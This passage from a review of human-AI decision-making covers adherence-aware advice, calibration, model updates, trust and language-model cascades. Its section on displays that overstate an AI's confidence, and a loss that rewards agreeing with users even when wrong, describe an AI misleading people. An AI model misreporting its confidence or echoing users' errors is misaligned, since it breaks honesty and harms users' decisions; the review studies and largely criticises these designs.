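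The methods so far treat cases as separate. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, an operations research paper by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, deals with decisions that affect later ones, such as the steps of a treatment. As before, $\theta$ is the probability that a person follows the advice instead of her usual practice, but she now makes this choice separately at each step. The best advice can then depend on $\theta$, because following one piece of advice may lead to a situation that her usual practice handles badly. In one of the paper's examples, retold here as a medical case, the usual treatment is worth 0.50. A new drug is worth 0.55 with the right follow-up, but −0.45 with the follow-up the doctor normally chooses. If she always follows advice, the system should recommend the new drug. If she follows each piece of advice half the time, recommending the drug yields an average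 of only 0.275. Recommending it is better than leaving her to her usual practice only if she follows more than 95% of the advice.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any $\theta$ strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which advice that ignores partial adherence leads to arbitrarily worse results than usual practice. Advice designed for the right $\theta$ can't do worse than usual practice, because the system can always recommend that practice. Finding this advice is no harder than ordinary planning, since developers can include partial adherence in the problem description and use standard algorithms.

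The paper's most useful theorem applies when developers know only that $\theta$ lies within a range. The advice with the best worst-case result is then the advice designed for the lowest value in that range. A related theorem covers people whose adherence varies between situations and over time, even in the most harmful way possible, as long as it never falls below that lowest value. Developers therefore need only a lower limit on how often a person accepts advice, and don't have to model exactly when she does.

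The benefit of accounting for partial adherence depends on what people do when they ignore the advice. In a simulation of machine maintenance, advice designed for full adherence fell up to 13% short of the best achievable result if the operator's habit was never to repair, but only 4% short if the habit was to repair a machine once it had broken. In a simplified treatment problem, the largest shortfall was 6.5% if the usual practice was always to give a low dose, and almost zero if it was always to give a high one. In the low-dose case, advice designed for full adherence was still the best available if people followed at least 82% of it.

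### What each method has to know

| Method | What developers must know about the person | What happens if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence weighting | Her confidence on each training case, and roughly how her threshold varies | The model is accurate on the wrong cases, and still advises on all of them |
| TeamRules | Her answers, her confidence and her responses to advice | It withholds useful advice or wastes her time, and can do harm if it misjudges who is right |
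| Adherence-aware advice | Her usual practice in every situation, and a lower limit on how often she follows advice | If she follows advice less often than the limit, the team can do worse than her usual practice |

Confidence weighting needs the least data but has no protection against a wrong acceptance model. In the 100-case example, a person who accepted every answer from model B would do worse than she does alone. An organisation could add Wolczynski and colleagues' safeguard and test the team before relying on the model.

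All these methods also assume that a person keeps responding to advice as she did when developers measured her behaviour. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest monitoring the adviser and retraining it when its performance drops. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet note that new data on adherence can be hard to obtain, because when the advice matches what a person would have done anyway, nobody can tell whether she followed it.

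## Can overstated confidence lead people to better decisions?

A developer can also keep an adviser's answers the same and change only the confidence displayed with them. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, trained a rule for doing this and found that people made better decisions when the display overstated the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues' team loss rewarded overstated confidence as a side effect, whereas this rule is designed to adjust the displayed confidence.

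### From a model of people to a confidence curve

Participants answered two-choice questions by moving a pointer along a scale, placing it further from the middle the surer they were. The AI's advice then appeared as a marker on the same scale, and participants could move their pointer again. In four tasks of 32 questions each, they judged the period of a painting, the US city in a photo, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, and a person's income level from census data.

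The "AI" was the average of answers from earlier participants who had received no advice. Such averages tend to beat a typical individual, and this one did on every task. Its confidence was roughly calibrated.

| Task | Participants | People alone | People after advice | Advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 68 | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| Cities | 79 | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 49 | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
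| Census | 50 | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

The last column excludes the random noise that the researchers added to the advice in this round. Even with the noise, the advice was right about 79% of the time, while participants who had seen it averaged about 76%. They would have done better by always following it, but they changed their response only about half the time.

Vodrahalli and colleagues used these 7,871 responses to fit a model of human behaviour with two stages, each a small neural network. The first predicts the probability $w$ that a person reacts to the advice at all. The second predicts how far she moves if she does. Both use her initial confidence, the displayed confidence, whether the two answers agree, and personal details such as age, education and opinion of AI. If $r_1$ is her first response and $r_2$ her predicted response after reacting, the expected loss on a question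 is

$$(1-w)\,\ell(r_1,y)+w\,\ell(r_2,y)$$

where $\ell$ is log-loss. This resembles Mahmood and colleagues' weighted loss, but here the display affects both $w$ and $r_2$.

The display itself has only two adjustable numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They act on log-odds, which are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a confidence of $p$, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 1.39. For the answer the AI favours,

$$\text{displayed log-odds}=\alpha\cdot\text{original log-odds}+\beta$$

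Neither $\alpha$ nor $\beta$ can be negative, so the AI's answer never changes. Setting $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ leaves the confidence unchanged. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=1$, 60% confidence becomes 80%, 80% becomes 92%, and every answer appears with at least 73% confidence.

Training adjusts $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by gradient descent while the two networks stay fixed. The networks' outputs change smoothly with the displayed confidence, so the method avoids the flat region that stopped Bansal and colleagues' training. The trained curve had a large $\beta$, so even answers the AI barely favoured appeared with fairly high confidence. The same curve applies to everyone, and the personal details are used only to fit the human model.

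### What happened with simulated and real people

When the researchers ran the fitted human model on the new display, the model's accuracy rose by 0.7 points with advice that was 75% accurate, 1.9 points at 79%, and 3.1 points at 85%.

They then recruited 50 new US participants for each task and randomly gave each person the original or the modified display. Accuracy rose on nearly every task, and more on art and cities, where the advice was better. In a UK test of the same curve with 50 people per task, accuracy rose by 8.5 points on art and 1.7 on cities. The improvement was statistically significant across the US and UK data combined (p = 0.009). The estimates for single tasks are much less certain, since each compares two groups of about 25 people.

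### A better signal or just a push?

People may have gained simply because they followed good advice more often. If a person's reliance on the advice doesn't depend on who is right, the team's accuracy is again a weighted average of the person's accuracy and the advice's, and higher reliance gives the advice more weight. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and a display raises her reliance from 50% to 70%. The team's accuracy rises from 80% to 84% if the advice is 90% accurate, but falls from 65% to 63% if the advice is 60% accurate.

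In the experiments, the advice was always more accurate than the people, so each ten-point rise in reliance would add 2.6 points of accuracy on art and 1.7 on cities, but only 0.8 on census and 0.5 on sarcasm. This fits the finding that gains were larger where the advice was more accurate.

An extra test on art supports this reading. Vodrahalli and colleagues divided 100 people among four displays, two of which showed the same confidence for every answer and so gave no hint about which answers to trust. After adjustment for people's first responses, advice raised accuracy by 19.0 points with the original display, 28.5 with the trained curve, 29.1 with a constant display near the top of the scale, and 26.5 with a constant display of about 75%. The 75% display understated the accuracy of the advice, which was 90%. The groups had only 23 to 28 people each, but the larger gains don't seem to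 have come from better information about which answers to trust.

A uniform push can at most make people follow all of the advice, so it can't make the team more accurate than the advice itself. To do better, people must follow the advice more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Vodrahalli and colleagues' theoretical examples suggest a more selective display. Suppose someone is 75% sure of her answer and accepts advice only if the AI looks over 10 points surer than she is. If the AI is 82% sure of a different answer and both are calibrated, showing 86% makes her switch to the answer that is more likely to be right. If the AI is only 70% sure, the display should show its actual confidence, because switching would lower her chance of being right. The trained curve can't make this distinction because it doesn't use her confidence.

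Overstatement did harm in a later experiment where the AI was only slightly better than the people. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify which of three cities a photo showed. People alone were right 65.1% of the time and the AI 70%. Only its average displayed confidence differed between groups:

| Average displayed confidence | Disagreements and other advice: adoption rate | Gain in accuracy |
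|---|---|---|
| 60% (understated) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overstated) | 70% | 7.2 points |

People who saw overstated confidence followed the AI more often, but they also accepted more of its wrong answers. The gain from calibrated confidence would bring people to about 77% accuracy, well above the AI alone. Pushing people to follow the AI more on every question could not achieve that.

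### Confidence that is truthful and usable

Calibrated confidence can still be hard to use because it is correct only on average. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that it can even prevent a person from making the best decisions when she acts sensibly, meaning that higher confidence, her own or the AI's, never makes her less likely to act.

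In this invented example, a doctor makes an initial judgment about each of 400 patients before she sees the AI's estimate of the probability of disease. The table shows how many patients are ill.

| | AI displays 40% | AI displays 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor leans against disease | 10 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Doctor leans towards disease | 70 of 100 | 45 of 100 |

The AI is calibrated, since 40% of the patients in the first column and 60% in the second are ill. The doctor's own leaning is informative too. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should treat only the top-right and bottom-left groups, which gives 290 correct decisions. But then, among patients she suspects are ill, she would treat those the AI puts at 40% and not those it puts at 60%. A doctor who takes higher AI confidence as a reason to treat can make at most 280 correct decisions.

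Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the AI's confidence human-aligned if the true chance of disease never falls when either the doctor's confidence or the AI's rises. Developers can achieve this through a form of multicalibration, in which they calibrate the AI separately at each level of the doctor's confidence. They group past cases by how sure the doctor was, divide each group into bins by the AI's original confidence, and replace that confidence with the actual frequency of disease in each bin. In the example, the AI would display 10% and 75% in the top row, and 70% and 45% in the bottom row. The doctor can now treat every patient above 50% and get all 290 right. Each number also matches the actual frequency of disease among the patients it describes. However, the doctor must record her own judgement first, and developers need enough past cases at every level of her confidence.

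The evidence that this helps real people is mixed. In a larger set of responses from Vodrahalli and colleagues' four tasks, people with advice outperformed the advice alone only on the cities task, which had the best alignment. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez advise caution, because differences between four tasks can't show that alignment was the cause.

*Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (2025) tested this directly in an experiment with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw the AI's probability and could change their guess. The researchers varied alignment by skewing which cards people saw. When a participant's first guess was not the best one, people in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to finish with the best guess. But those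 groups also saw different cards, so their different first impressions may partly explain the result. A cleaner comparison kept the distribution of cards the same and recalibrated the AI's confidence. This reduced the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, but made people only 2 percentage points more likely to finish with the best guess.

Alignment may matter more over time. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, prove that it can make good decisions easier to learn. If a person has four levels of confidence and the AI has ten, she would otherwise have to learn what to do in 40 combinations. With perfect alignment, she needs to learn only four cut-offs for the AI's confidence, one for each level of her own. They ran learning algorithms on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks, and the algorithms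 that used these cut-offs learned faster on every task except census. Nobody has yet shown that people learn faster this way too.

### When people find out

Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback on individual questions, so their participants had little chance to notice the overstatement. With feedback, people can learn to correct for it. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI's answer was right based on its displayed confidence, and told them the result each time. When the AI was overconfident, their judgements were 55% accurate in the first ten of 50 rounds and 87% accurate in the last ten. An inflated display may therefore lose its effect wherever people regularly find out whether the AI was right.

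Telling people that an AI overstates its confidence can also reduce their trust in it. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants how well calibrated their AI was and gave them feedback during ten practice questions. Among those with an overconfident AI, the share who recognised the overconfidence rose from 26% to 74%, but the group now adopted the AI's advice only 46% of the time. They had become too reluctant to take its correct advice, and their accuracy improved by 8.0 points, compared with 12.5 points for people who had a calibrated AI and the same support.

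The best display also depends on whether the aim is a good decision now or better judgement later. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells were cancerous, practised with a 94% accurate AI, and then worked without it. Only those who had seen understated confidence became better calibrated. They had started out overconfident and became more cautious, but they didn't get better at telling which cells were hard to classify. The paper rejects covert misreporting and recommends keeping the AI's calibrated probability available alongside any version adjusted for teaching.

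Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their AI "can mislead the user" and say their methods are not currently suitable for practical use. They present the work as a reason to model human behaviour when designing AI. But they argue that a version could be deployed if developers had an accurate enough model of how people respond.

### The confidence of language models

Language models often overstate their confidence without any such curve. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted three models from 2024, in five languages, to express how sure they were. About 15% of the answers that GPT-4o worded with near certainty were wrong, as were 49% of the smallest model's. People relied heavily on such answers, and even more on answers with no expression of confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*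 (2026) asked models how confident they were in each of four competing options. These figures should add up to 100%, but the totals averaged 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the models treated the answers as their own, and 135% to 243% when a user supplied them.

For models like these, lowering expressed confidence may help more than raising it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) showed 210 people an AI worker's messages about where it had placed puzzle pieces. The worker had placed only 36% correctly. People accepted 78% of its wrong moves when the messages were generic and 36% when they were hedged. Hedging also helped people tell right moves from wrong ones. When the model's own uncertainty determined which messages to hedge, people accepted 50% of the wrong moves and did not improve similarly at telling right moves from wrong ones.

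People's confidence in an answer also depends on how it is written. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. Wording that matched the model's internal confidence brought people's trust closer to its real accuracy. Adding uncertainty marks may do less. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marks on single words, on relations or on the whole answer made no significant difference to people's confidence in the response.

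## What changes when a model's errors affect how far people trust it?

Most of the acceptance models so far predict a person's response from the current case alone. But people also remember how the AI did on earlier cases. An error can therefore hurt the team's performance if a person accepts the wrong answer, and also if it changes which answers she accepts later.

### Learning where a model fails

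In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn where a model tends to make mistakes. They call the line between the cases a model gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. A person's mental model is her idea of where that boundary is.

In their online game, objects pass along a factory line and an AI called Marvin recommends whether to label each one as defective. The worker either accepts the recommendation or presses a button that finds the right answer. Accepting a right recommendation earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents, and pressing the button earns nothing. The worker sees the result each time. The researchers made the rule for defects random, so workers could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong. If Marvin is right on 80 of 100 objects, a worker who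 accepts every recommendation ends with nothing, while one who knows which recommendations are wrong earns $3.20.

Workers learned as the game went on, and their earnings moved closer to the best possible. In one case, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. The worker first learned to overrule it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and made most of her mistakes before round 45.

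Simple error boundaries were easier to learn. Workers earned more when one rule, such as "red and square", covered all the errors than when two rules did. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features. Random errors were the hardest to learn. When Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, the share of workers making the right choice stayed close to half. Such errors also reduce the earnings of a worker who knows the rule perfectly, because she earns an average of 1 cent instead of 4 for each object outside it.

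Bansal and colleagues conclude that equally accurate models can produce different team results, and that slightly lower accuracy may be worth accepting in exchange for more predictable errors. They suggest building predictability into the training loss but give no method for it. Their evidence may overstate how well people learn, since they had only 25 workers per condition and left out the lowest-scoring quarter.

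### Updates that add unfamiliar errors

What a person has learned about one model may be wrong for its replacement. Bansal and colleagues tested this on the same platform in their other 2019 study, which has a short version titled *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Halfway through 150 rounds, they replaced an 80% accurate model with one that was 85% accurate. Team performance improved if the new model made no unfamiliar errors and fell if it made some.

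In the factory game, a more accurate model can reduce a worker's earnings. Suppose she knows which 80 of every 100 objects the old model gets right. She accepts those answers, checks the rest, and earns $3.20. The new model gets 85 right, but 10 of its 15 errors are on objects the old one got right. If she keeps her habits, she accepts 70 right answers and 10 wrong ones and earns $1.20. If all 15 errors were on objects she already checks, she would still earn $3.20, and $3.40 once she learned which five additional answers she could accept.

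The compatibility score measures how much of the old model's success survives an update:

$$\text{compatibility}=\frac{\text{cases that both models get right}}{\text{cases that the old model gets right}}$$

The harmful update scores 70/80, or 0.875, and the harmless one scores 1. To raise the score, developers add a penalty for new errors to the loss. If $m_1$ is the old model and $m_2$ the new one, training minimises

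$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell(m_2(x_i),y_i)\;+\;\gamma\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[m_1(x_i)=y_i]\;\ell(m_2(x_i),y_i)$$

This gives every case the old model got right a weight of $1+\gamma$ and every other case a weight of 1. Like Mahmood and colleagues' confidence weights, these weights are fixed before training starts. Setting them requires no data about the person, but it does require assuming that she trusts the old model where it was right.

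Bansal and colleagues also simulated updates in three high-stakes domains. Training on more data made the models more accurate, but their compatibility could be surprisingly low. Changing $\gamma$ let developers trade some accuracy for compatibility. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fits the penalty to each user. In one test, picking the best of eight versions for each user improved the trade-off by 12.7% on average, but the gains varied widely and some versions made it worse.

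People may not notice that a model has changed. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. It also cites evidence that telling people about an update can help repair trust after failures. Announcing an update costs much less than retraining, but it doesn't show people where the new errors are.

### When disagreement costs trust

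Workers in the factory game see at once whether Marvin was right, but a college admissions officer may wait years to learn whether a model was right about an admitted student, and never learns how a rejected applicant would have done. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that people without feedback judge a model partly by whether it agrees with them.

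In one experiment, participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their date again, then saw a model's prediction and could change their own. The first 20 of 30 tasks were ones that people in a pilot study had felt confident about, though not always correctly. Depending on the group, the model agreed with the majority view on 40%, 70% or 100% of these. The level of agreement significantly affected how much participants relied on the model in the last ten tasks. Similarly, in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), which studied advice in general, people without feedback reported more trust in advisers who agreed with them, but not in those who were more accurate.

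In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin and colleagues built this pattern into a model of when people accept advice. As in Mahmood and colleagues' version, the person keeps her own answer whenever her confidence is above a threshold. When she is unsure, she adopts the AI's answer with probability $r$, which equals the share of confident cases on which the AI agrees with her. If the AI contradicts her on 30% of the cases where she is confident, she accepts its advice on 70% of the cases where she is unsure.

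Let $\delta$ be the rate of disagreement on confident cases, so that $r=1-\delta$. If $e_h$ and $e_m$ are the person's and the model's error rates on unsure cases, the team's error rate on those cases is

$$e_m+(e_h-e_m)\,\delta \;=\; e_h-r\,(e_h-e_m)$$

Adding her own errors on the confident cases gives the team loss. On the right-hand side, the improvement over the person alone is her reliance multiplied by the model's advantage on unsure cases.

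The earlier example with 100 cases shows how this affects models A and B. The person is right on 90% of the 60 cases where they are confident and half of the 40 where they are unsure. The table's figures apply when each case has two possible answers and errors are unrelated.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on confident cases | 90% | 60% |
| Agrees with her on confident cases | 82% | 58% |
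| Advantage over her on unsure cases | 10 points | 30 points |
| Extra right answers for the team | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Team total | 77.3 | 81.0 |

B's lead over A was eight cases when she always took advice on cases she was unsure about, and it is now 3.7. She never adopts B's errors on the cases she is confident about, but those errors still hurt the team because they lead her to ignore some of B's good advice. Even so, A would be the better teammate only if B agreed with her on fewer than 27% of the cases she is confident about.

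The loss rewards the model for agreeing with the person, even when she is wrong. A later section discusses whether this could lead the model to copy her mistakes.

### The conflict between agreeing and correcting

Under this team loss, a model should agree with the person where she is confident and be right where she is unsure. The better its advice is where she is unsure, the more the team loses when she trusts it less. Ten more points of disagreement would reduce the team's right answers by 0.4 with A and by 1.2 with B.

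Amin and colleagues prove that a single model can face a steep trade-off between these aims. Suppose developers adjust its parameters slightly in the direction that reduces disagreement fastest. The theorem gives a lower limit on $T$, the rise in loss on unsure cases for each unit of disagreement removed:

$$T\;\ge\;\frac{R}{2\alpha-1}\cdot\frac{d_c}{d_a}\cdot(-\cos\phi)$$

Here $d_a$ is the distance from the model's parameters to those of the best agreeing model, and $d_c$ is the distance to those of the best correcting model. $\phi$ is the angle between the gradients of the two losses, $R$ compares how sharply the losses curve, and $\alpha$ is the person's accuracy on confident cases.

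A model with one parameter, $\theta$, illustrates the result. Suppose its disagreement loss is $\theta^2$ and its loss on unsure cases is $(1-\theta)^2$. The best agreeing model then has $\theta=0$ and the best correcting model has $\theta=1$. Near a given $\theta$, each unit of disagreement loss removed adds $(1-\theta)/\theta$ units of loss on unsure cases. This rate rises steeply as the model approaches full agreement, from 1 at $\theta=0.5$ to 9 at 0.1 and 99 at 0.01.

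The proof uses a logistic loss with a penalty on large weights. It assumes that there are two possible answers and that the person's errors are independent of the model's once the true answer is known. The trade-off grows without limit only if the two best models differ and the gradients keep pointing in sufficiently opposite directions near the best agreeing model.

The theorem does not fully support Amin and colleagues' conclusion that one model is not enough under realistic conditions. Near the minimum of any smooth loss, further improvement is tiny, so each unit of improvement can greatly increase another loss with a different minimum. This is true of any two conflicting objectives, whether or not people are involved. The important question is whether the best models for the two objectives really differ. Agreement matters in the confident cases and correction in the unsure ones, so the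 conflict comes largely from limited capacity, as with the earlier methods.

### Two specialists and a routing rule

Their solution is an ensemble, a system that combines two specialist models. One learns to predict the person's own answers, mainly from cases where she is confident, and the other learns the true answers, mainly from cases where she is unsure. For each new case, the system shows her only one model's advice.

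The ideal router would know whether the person is confident. Developers usually can't observe this, so Amin and colleagues use the Rational Routing Shortcut, which shows the answer of whichever specialist is more confident. They prove that the shortcut lowers the team's accuracy by at most $\varepsilon$ compared with the ideal router, under two conditions. Whenever the person is confident, the agreeing specialist must be at least as confident as the correcting one. If the agreeing specialist is more confident when the person is unsure, it must be at most $\varepsilon$ less likely to be right than the correcting one. These conditions come close to assuming that the shortcut works.

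Another theorem gives the smallest possible gain from using two models:

$$\text{gain}\;\ge\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,(2\alpha-1)\,\mu\,p(1-p)\,D^2$$

$D$ is the distance between the specialists' parameters, $\mu$ measures how sharply the losses curve, and $p$ is the share of confident cases. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even split but 0.09 if 90% of cases are of one kind. Simulated college admissions followed the predicted pattern. However, the single model in the theorem minimises a weighted sum of disagreement and error, not the team loss. For a model trained on the team loss, Amin and colleagues say only that the bound remains indicative.

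### The results on WoofNette

Amin and colleagues also tested the ensemble on WoofNette, the photographs from Mahmood and colleagues' experiment. Half of its ten classes are everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and half are dog breeds, which they often confuse. For the team results, the researchers simulated the people, estimating their answers and confidence from a pilot study with real people and using the acceptance model to determine when they took advice. The researchers also stopped training the networks at about 65% accuracy, roughly the human level, so that the person could still contribute.

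| System | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Agreeing specialist | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Correcting specialist | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single team-trained model | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Ensemble, routed by the person's confidence | 80.4% | 74.8% |
| Ensemble, routed by the shortcut | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The simulated person was right 65.1% of the time on her own. The agreeing specialist made her less accurate, presumably because she came to trust it and then got poor advice on the cases where she used it.

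The single team-trained model is the clearest example of a less accurate model making a better teammate. It was 4.9 points less accurate than the standard model, but its team was 1.8 points more accurate than the standard model's team and, unlike that team, achieved complementarity. The gain is still small for a test in which people behave exactly as the training assumed. Accounting for trust was most of the difficulty in building the model, and it seems to have added little. The correcting specialist was trained with confidence weights like those of Mahmood and colleagues, which ignore trust, yet its team was only 0.9 points less accurate than the team-trained model's.

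The ensemble's team did best, but this is weak evidence against training for accuracy, because the ensemble was also the most accurate AI in the table. Each specialist was less accurate than the standard model, but the person saw their combined advice, which was 12.8 points more accurate than the standard model. The ensemble also did 7.5 points better alone than with the person, who kept overruling it. If an AI could make these decisions by itself, using the ensemble alone would be the best choice in the table.

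The comparison is also uneven because the ensemble has two networks, while every other system has one. Each specialist network was probably strong on its own kind of image and weak on the other, so choosing the more confident one raised accuracy for reasons unrelated to trust. This method even beat the router that had access to the person's confidence, both alone and in the team. A fairer test would compare the ensemble with a single larger network, or with two networks trained and combined for accuracy alone.

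The paper's "9%" gain over the standard model and "6%" gain over the single team-trained model are relative improvements. In absolute terms, they are 6 and 4.2 percentage points, respectively.

### Does trust really depend on agreement?

Amin and colleagues did not test their acceptance model on real people in this work, and the experiments by Lu and Yin behind it suggest an important limit. Lu and Yin repeated their study but told participants the AI model's overall accuracy on the first 20 tasks, either 50% or 80%. Reliance then depended mostly on that figure and no longer on agreement with the model. In a third experiment, confident disagreement reduced reliance only if people had agreed with the model mostly on tasks they felt confident about.

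More recent evidence also suggests that whether an AI fails on easy or hard tasks matters less when people can see how well it does. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of ten diagrams, either the easiest or the hardest ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new task and earn 50 cents if it succeeded.

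Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. People are presumably most confident about the easy diagrams, so the acceptance model would predict a larger difference. But participants had seen each result and a summary of the error rate, and in Lu and Yin's study this kind of information removed most of the effect of agreement.

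*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) tested whether people trust an AI less right after it disagrees with them. When an AI contradicted something participants were almost certain of and they hardly changed their minds, they adjusted their estimate on the next task 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% otherwise. Accounting for differences between participants, rounds and cases reduced this gap to 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Trust might still fall slowly over many disagreements, which a comparison of single rounds could miss.

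The acceptance model is therefore most plausible where people rarely learn whether the AI was right. Elsewhere, telling people how accurate the AI is may improve team performance more than training the AI to agree with them.

### When people guess an agent's goal

People also use a system's behaviour to work out what it will do next. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) trained AI agents to account for this. In their game, a person and an agent move around a grid at the same time and score if they reach matching goals. They can't communicate, so each has to infer the other's goal from its movements.

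The researchers trained one agent with a simulated partner that ignores the agent's movements, and another, the belief-aware agent, with a partner that uses those movements to infer the agent's goal. With a simulated person who made such inferences, the belief-aware agent scored 0.77 and the other agent 0.66. With a simulated person who did not, the belief-aware agent scored 0.58 and the other 0.63, so a wrong assumption about people lowered the score here too.

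Unlike the WoofNette test, this work included real people, 400 online workers. Those paired with the belief-aware agent did significantly better than those paired with any of the four alternatives. Yu and colleagues caution that their agent relies on past data and on people's behaviour and beliefs staying stable, whereas people may understand an AI better the longer they work with it.

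## How are language models trained to hand over hard queries?

A language model can defer to another language model instead of a person. In a cascade, every query goes to a small, cheap model first, and the system passes some queries to a larger model, whose answer is final. The larger model is much easier to predict than a person, because developers can run it on any query and see what it answers.

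### Why the small model's overall accuracy is the wrong target

Suppose a company receives 60 easy queries and 40 hard ones. Its developers can choose between two small models, C and D, each of which costs a fifth as much to run as the large model. *I Know What I Don't Know* (Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ratio to illustrate a cascade.

| Who answers | Right on the 60 easy queries | Right on the 40 hard queries | Total right | Cost |
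|---|---|---|---|---|
| C alone | 51 | 20 | 71 | 20 |
| D alone | 57 | 8 | 65 | 20 |
| Large model alone | 58 | 34 | 92 | 100 |
| C, handing over the hard queries | 51 | 34 | 85 | 60 |
| D, handing over the hard queries | 57 | 34 | 91 | 60 |

The cascade gets six more queries right with D than with C, even though D alone gets six fewer right than C. D's 32 errors on the hard queries don't lower the cascade's accuracy because the large model answers those queries. The cascade with D is almost as accurate as the large model alone and costs 40% less.

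D is better only if the system hands over the right queries. If it handed over 40 at random, the cascade would average 79 correct answers with C and 76 with D. The small model therefore has to be correct on the queries it keeps and have low confidence on the ones it would get wrong.

Every query goes through the small model, including those it passes on. If $c_S$ and $c_L$ are the costs of the two models and $r$ is the share of queries handed over, the average cost per query is

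$$c_S + r\,c_L$$

A cascade saves money only if $r$ is below $1-c_S/c_L$. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, costs four times as much per token (a word or part of a word) as the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. If both use the same number of tokens, a cascade from Sol to Astra is cheaper than Astra alone only when Sol keeps more than a quarter of the queries.

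### Choosing which queries to hand over

The simplest rule is a confidence threshold. The small model answers a query if its confidence is high enough and otherwise hands it to the large model. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) compares this with the best possible rule, which is to hand over a query if the large model's chance of being right exceeds the small model's by more than the cost of the call. The same principle applies when deferring to a person. A threshold uses only the small model's chance. Suppose the small model has a 30% chance of being right on one query and the large model 35%, while on another query the chances are 60% and 95%. A threshold hands over the first query before the second, although the large model adds 5 percentage points on the first and 35 on the second.

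Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that a threshold works as well as the best rule if the large model helps most on the queries the small model is least likely to get right. This is true, for example, when the large model is equally reliable on every query.

They also tested image classifiers in settings where that condition fails. In one test, the second model was a dog specialist, trained on all the dog photographs in a large collection but few of the others. The threshold sent it photographs of other things that were hard for the first model, which the specialist could not help with. In another test, they gave random labels to the training images of up to 25 of 100 classes. Neither model could do better than chance on these classes, so handing over their images gained nothing. Thresholds also did poorly when some classes were much rarer in training than in use, because the larger model was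 more accurate on the rare classes and the threshold did not account for this.

A learned deferral rule did better in all these settings. It is a small extra network that uses the first model's probabilities to predict how much the second model would help. In one version, the training target is 1 if only the second model is right, −1 if only the first is right, and 0 otherwise. Both models stay fixed, and the second one doesn't have to run before the system decides whether to defer. But when the second model was an ordinary generalist, the learned rule did little or no better than a threshold. It also overfit in one dog test, where it worked well on its training data but failed on new images, although it had only two small hidden layers.

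A threshold is therefore a reasonable starting point for language models when the larger model is better at nearly everything. Its main weakness in that case is probably that it hands over queries neither model can answer, so the larger model runs for no benefit.

Both of these rules need the small model to run first. A router instead chooses a model from the query alone, before either model runs. In the example above, a router that made the same choices would lower the cost from 60 to 52 plus the cost of running the router, because the small model would not run on the 40 hard queries. But the router has to estimate a query's difficulty without knowing the small model's confidence in its answer. Rabanser and colleagues prefer to use that confidence, which they say is typically cheaper than a separate router.

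### How confident is a model in a long answer?

An image classifier gives one probability for its answer, but a language model gives one for each token it writes. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) studied how to combine these token probabilities into a single score.

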